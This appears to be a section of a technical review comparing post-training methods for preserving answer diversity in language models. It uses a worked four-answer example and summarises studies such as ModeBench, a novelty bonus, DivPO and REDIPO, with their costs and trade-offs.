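The results so far come from different models, tasks and budgets, so it is hard to tell which method gives the most variety for a given loss of quality. A prompt with only four possible answers, A to D, allows an exact comparison. A is the best answer and is already common. B and C are almost as good, but C is rare. D is bad but common.

| | A | B | C | D |
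|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Probability under the reference policy | 40% | 15% | 5% | 40% |

A good method should remove D but keep C possible. We assume that all rewards are correct, except for one deliberate swap in the ensemble, and that training reaches its exact optimum.

The KL penalty has β = 0.1, which gives entropy and cross-entropy a weight of 0.1 each. The entropy bonus adds 0.1 to the weight on entropy, for a total of α = 0.2, and leaves the weight on cross-entropy unchanged. The ensemble is an equal mixture of two policies trained with β = 0.1, but the second was trained with the rewards for A and B swapped. Best-of-4 sampling draws from the reference policy and breaks ties at random.

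| Method | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | C among four outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 40% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 0.660 | 19% |
| KL penalty alone | 84.4% | 11.6% | 3.9% | 0.03% | 0.984 | 15% |
| Entropy bonus added | 62.3% | 23.2% | 13.4% | 1.1% | 0.954 | 44% |
| Two policies mixed | 65.5% | 29.6% | 4.9% | 0.04% | 0.965 | 18% |
| Best-of-4 | 87.0% | 7.8% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0.969 | 10% |

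The KL-penalised policy makes D about 3,000 (e^8) times less likely, and B and C 2.7 times less likely, relative to A. Nearly all of its gain over the reference comes from removing D.

The entropy bonus makes C more likely by halving the effect of the reward gap in the exponent and by taking the square root of the reference probabilities, which cuts A's initial lead over C from 8:1 to 2.8:1. Doubling β in the ordinary KL penalty would only halve the effect of the reward gap, giving an expected reward of 0.966 and a 21% chance of seeing C. With the bonus, D becomes only 55 times less likely relative to A, so it reappears in about one response in 90.

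The ensemble gains little because its two policies differ in how much they favour A and B, and neither is rewarded for favouring C. Its expected reward falls because the second policy produces B nearly half the time. This lower reward is a loss only if A is better for everyone. If the two sets of rewards described two groups of users, the mixture would serve them more evenly.

Best-of-4 returns A whenever A is among the candidates, which happens 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴). It can return C only when A is absent, and even then it usually returns B. Two thirds of its shortfall in reward comes from the 2.6% of cases where all four candidates are D.

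### What changes with equal sampling and different numbers

Best-of-4 generated 16 responses to deliver four, while the other methods generated only four. If every method generates 16 and all are kept, C appears among them with probability 47% for the KL-penalised policy, 55% for the ensemble, 56% for the reference policy and 90% for the policy with the entropy bonus. The best-of-4 candidates therefore contained C more than half the time, and selection discarded it. A program that showed every distinct answer scoring above 0.85 would keep C without generating more responses.

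Some of these results depend heavily on the chosen numbers:

- **What the ensemble members disagree about.** If the second policy had learned from rewards with A and C swapped, the mixture would have an expected reward of 0.971 and include C 40% of the time. That is close to the entropy bonus in coverage, with a higher reward and almost no D.
- **The number of bad answers.** Suppose D stands for 1,000 different bad answers with the same total probability. The entropy bonus would then give them 27% of responses and expected reward would fall to 0.76. The other methods' results would not change.
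- **The size of the reward gap.** If B and C scored 0.999, the KL-penalised policy would include C 29% of the time. Best-of-4 would stay at 10%, because it uses only the ranking.

The odds between B and C are less sensitive. As long as B and C have equal rewards, the KL penalty and best-of-4 keep the reference policy's ratio of 3 to 1, and the entropy bonus reduces it to 1.7 to 1.

### A benchmark that counts different correct solutions

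Real training rarely reaches the optimum, so the comparison also needs experiments that test several remedies under the same protocol. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built ModeBench for this purpose. Its five kinds of problem are colouring graphs, reaching a target number by arithmetic (Countdown), writing short Python functions that find factors, carrying out algebra steps, and putting together snacks that satisfy nutritional limits. A program checks each response and identifies which solution it gives, so rewording a solution does not count as variety.

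Their main measure is the chance that two correct responses to the same prompt give different solutions. If A, B and C count as correct in the four-answer example, the KL-penalised policy scores 0.27, the entropy bonus 0.53, the ensemble 0.48 and best-of-4 0.20. The ensemble comes close to the entropy bonus because it splits its responses between A and B, even though it rarely gives C. The measure therefore depends more on how evenly a policy spreads its responses over its usual solutions than on how often it gives rare ones.

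Training with verifiable rewards lowered this score in 14 of 15 comparisons with Qwen2.5-3B. Most of the tests of remedies used the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, with five random seeds per condition and Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, as the baseline. These are averages over the five kinds of problem:

| Training | Pass@8 | Chance that two correct responses differ |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 8 passes, 16 responses per prompt | 44.4% | 0.004 |
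| 12 passes | 43.4% | 0.013 |
| 24 responses per prompt | 43.5% | 0.008 |
| Replay of distinct solutions | 74.8% | 0.376 |

The methods in the middle two rows do 50% more sampling during training and gain almost nothing. Replay, the method that d'Aliberti and colleagues propose, samples no more than the baseline. When the policy finds a new correct solution to a training prompt, the algorithm stores one example. Later updates raise the probability of the stored examples, even after the policy has stopped sampling those solutions, and give each solution for a prompt equal weight however often the policy found it. In their runs, replay added 2.4% to training time.

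Part of replay's gain in accuracy is due to how badly the baseline did. On the Python problems, only 1.5% of the baseline's groups contained both right and wrong responses, so it had almost nothing to learn from, while replay always had stored successes to train on. Storing one solution per prompt recovered 58% of the diversity gain. With a 7-billion-parameter model, run once on each kind of problem, replay clearly raised diversity on graph colouring and Countdown but slightly lowered it on the snack problems.

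The KL penalty worked where the starting model was already varied and accurate. At β = 0.3, it reached 82.5% pass@8 and a diversity score of 0.93 on the snack problems, compared with 79.7% and 0.56 for replay. On algebra, the same penalty cut pass@8 to 20.7%, while replay reached 81.6%.

The evidence on entropy bonuses is thinner. When d'Aliberti and colleagues tuned the baseline for accuracy, a bonus with weight 0.001 was the best setting for Countdown and algebra. It raised pass@8 from 49.3% to 63.5% on Countdown and by 3 points on algebra, with each figure averaged over two seeds. They report the tuned runs' diversity only for two other kinds of problem, where a lower learning rate had worked best, so it is unclear whether the bonus kept solutions diverse. A different bonus, which rewarded correct solutions that had been rare in earlier samples, raised the average diversity score by at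 most 0.02.

Neither changing the temperature nor drawing more responses recovered the solutions the trained policy had lost. At six temperatures from 0.5 to 2, the baseline's diversity score never exceeded 0.021 on any kind of problem with enough correct responses to measure. Drawing more responses cannot raise this score because it measures the policy rather than the sample, so counts of distinct solutions are a better test of large samples. On 16 algebra problems per difficulty level, drawing 64 responses instead of eight produced essentially no new solutions from the trained models.

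GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, also gave a narrow range of answers. With 512 responses per problem, it found on average 1.3 to 3.8 of the several hundred valid Python solutions, depending on difficulty, and 4.9 to 6.9 of about 16 valid snacks. There was no earlier version to compare it with, so these results do not show that reinforcement learning caused the narrowness.

Pooling did better on average for the same number of responses. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested seven commercial and open models, comparing eight responses from one model with four from each of two models. All 21 pairs produced more distinct solutions than the average of their two members, by 0.12 to 0.27 solutions per problem. Only ten pairs beat their better member, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' small test of pooling.

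### An entropy bonus and a novelty bonus on the same puzzles

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, directly compared an entropy bonus with a bonus for unusual correct answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model only on logic puzzles, first with supervised fine-tuning on puzzle solutions and then with reinforcement learning using GSPO. They tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems.

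Their novelty bonus works as follows:

1. Give each correct response to the frozen fine-tuned model, and calculate how improbable that model finds each token.
2. Average this value over the 100 most improbable tokens. Responses run to about 25,000 tokens, most of them predictable, so an average over all tokens hardly differs between responses.
3. Compare each score with those of the other correct responses to the same prompt, in standard deviations, with a limit of 2 either way.
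4. Multiply by 0.1 and add the result to the reward.

A correct response 1.5 standard deviations more surprising than average gains 0.15, and one that is less surprising than average by the same amount loses 0.15. Wrong responses get no bonus, whereas an ordinary entropy bonus also rewards spreading probability over wrong responses. The frozen model gives the bonus a fixed target while the policy changes.

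A full reinforcement learning run took about 560 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200s, so Maniparambil and colleagues screened the alternatives in pilots that used two kinds of puzzle, shorter responses and roughly a sixth of the compute. The table shows each run's result at its best step.

| Bonus | Scale | GPU-hours | Pass@8 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, added to the loss | pilot | about 93 | 12.4% | 28.0% |
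| Entropy, added to the advantages | pilot | about 93 | 8.9% | 17.0% |
| The same with a KL penalty | pilot | about 93 | 5.5% | 14.0% |
| Novelty | pilot | about 93 | 13.1% | 28.0% |
| None | full | about 560 | 12.6% | 29.0% |
| Novelty | full | about 560 | 16.4% | 36.0% |

In the pilots, the ordinary entropy bonus and the novelty bonus tied at 28.0%. The entropy run peaked at step 5 and then got worse, while the novelty run stayed stable through step 20. A developer could have matched the novelty bonus with the entropy bonus by saving the right checkpoint, but would have had to test many checkpoints to find it. Every pilot used a bonus, so there is no baseline for judging whether either one helped.

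At full scale, the novelty bonus beat training without a bonus by 7 points. Producing the novelty model took about 632 GPU-hours, including fine-tuning. The gain is uncertain because it comes from 100 problems and one run of each kind. The novelty model solved 16 problems that the other model missed, and missed 9 that the other solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The novelty checkpoint was also chosen for its mathematics score. On two easier tests, the differences in pass@32 were +1.3 and −2.0 points.

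Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the gain to recovery from mistakes. They trained a classifier to label passages of reasoning and found that ordinary reinforcement learning cut tentative hypotheses by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The novelty bonus restored backtracking to its earlier level and tentative hypotheses to about 60% of their earlier level. But on the 16 problems that only the novelty model solved, just 3 of the 24 successful responses contained one of the recovery patterns they had singled out, so most of those successes must have another explanation.

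### Training directly on varied answers

Instead of adding a bonus, a developer can choose training examples that show the model which variety to keep. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, introduced, changes only which pairs DPO trains on:

1. Sample a pool of responses to each prompt and score them with a reward model.
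2. Put responses near the top of the reward range in one group and those near the bottom in another. A setting ρ determines how much of the range each group covers.
3. From the upper group, take the most unusual response as preferred. From the lower group, take the most typical one as rejected.

In the four-answer example, standard DPO would pair A with D. With ρ at 20%, the upper group contains every answer scoring at least 0.84, so DivPO would pair C with D if the pool contained C. With ρ at 10%, only A qualifies, so DivPO would choose the same pair as DPO.

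When Lanchantin and colleagues asked models to invent people with a name, a city and an occupation, 24% of the values from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were unique. After training on responses sampled during the run, the share was 9% with DPO and 54% with DivPO. On a second task, choosing five keywords for a story, DivPO at ρ = 30% used 75% more distinct words than DPO, and its reward was 6% lower. The researchers also varied β in DPO and the sampling temperature, but neither gave more variety than DivPO at the same reward. Both measures of variety count distinct words, so they don't capture differences in meaning.

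The method does much worse on NoveltyBench, a test that counts answers a user would consider different. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) compares it on this test with the paper's own method, REDIPO. The table shows the average number of distinct answers in ten responses.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | After DPO | After DivPO | After REDIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
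| Qwen3-4B | 8.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 8.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

REDIPO and DivPO get their candidates from different sources. For each prompt, REDIPO draws 16 responses from the instruction-tuned model and 16 from the base model, then has the instruction-tuned model rewrite the base model's answers in its own style. It removes unsafe and poor responses, pairs candidates with similar reward scores, and prefers the one in each pair that is less like its nearest neighbour in the pool. In the example, REDIPO could train the model to prefer C to A. DivPO would always reject D, so it could raise C's probability relative to A's only indirectly.

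Drawing on the base model also lets REDIPO restore answers that fine-tuning has made too rare to sample, which reward corrections such as MARA cannot do. Tests on OLMo-3-7B support this. Pairing the same candidates at random gave 5.8 distinct answers, almost the same as before training, and skipping the rewriting step gave 6.6.

DivPO's poor result is inconclusive because the developers of a competing method ran it. They judged how unusual a response was by the average probability of its tokens, which can favour odd wording over a different idea. *Diverse, not Short* (Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues) reports that common diversity measures, and even reward models, favour short responses, but REDIPO's responses stayed about as long as before.

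Quality held up fairly well under REDIPO. All three models complied with fewer harmful requests, and their scores on a set of hard user prompts hardly changed. But Llama's accuracy at following formatting instructions fell from 74% to 68%, and Qwen lost 0.4 points out of 10 on MT-Bench. A rival method weights each DPO pair by the diversity of the preferred response. When both methods used story prompts for training, Qwen gave more distinct answers under the rival method than under REDIPO (6.8 versus 5.9), but it scored lower on MT-Bench (5.3 versus 7.4) and complied with more harmful requests (30% versus 7.5%).

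REDIPO uses almost all of its compute before deployment. The developer generates about 266,000 texts from 5,535 prompts, including the rewrites, and Samuel and colleagues used at most 5 GPU-hours for any one training run. Best-of-4 sampling generates three extra responses per answer, so it would exceed 266,000 extra responses after about 89,000 answers.

Other methods reward diversity during reinforcement learning. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that Darling, which rewards quality and diversity together, improved both pass@1 and pass@k over training on quality alone. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) base their training objective on determinantal point processes, the family of models behind PoolDPP's selection rule. Both methods have to compare several responses with one another throughout training, whereas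 DivPO and REDIPO can prepare their pairs in advance.

### Combinations and costs

The best-tested combination is to train with an entropy method, then draw many samples and apply a checker, as in the mathematics experiments with Soft Preference Learning and the entropy controls. Mahajan and colleagues paired an ensemble with a checker, Shitanda and colleagues tried an entropy bonus in a robotics ensemble, and Bagirov and colleagues trained a policy for selection among k responses.

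No one seems to have tested whether users get more variety when a reward model selects from the outputs of a policy trained with an entropy bonus, or when all three methods are used together. In the four-answer example, best-of-4 sampling from the policy with the entropy bonus has an expected reward of 0.998, but four outputs selected this way include C only 3% of the time, compared with 44% without selection. Combining selection with an entropy bonus therefore makes sense only for a program that can use several candidates.

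The table adds training on varied pairs and replay to the three main methods.

| Method | When the cost falls | Effect on a single answer | Effect on coverage | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | During training | Often slightly worse | Better on some hard or open-ended tasks, but the gain may be only in wording | Probability spreads to nonsense, or entropy grows out of control |
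| Policy ensemble | During training and serving; low with shared weights, high with separate models | Usually worse if a random member answers | Better if members specialise and the system samples each one | Members give the same answers |
| Best-of-n sampling | At every answer: n responses and their scores | Better until the reward model's errors dominate | Unchanged among the candidates, usually lower among the kept responses | Over-optimisation, and the same top-scoring kind of answer for everyone |
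| Training on varied pairs | Before and during training | About the same, with some loss in following instructions | Better if the candidates include the missing answers | Little gain from a narrow pool, or a preference for odd or short text |
| Replay of distinct solutions | During training | Better in tests on small models | Better where a program can tell solutions apart | Cannot restore a solution that the policy never found |
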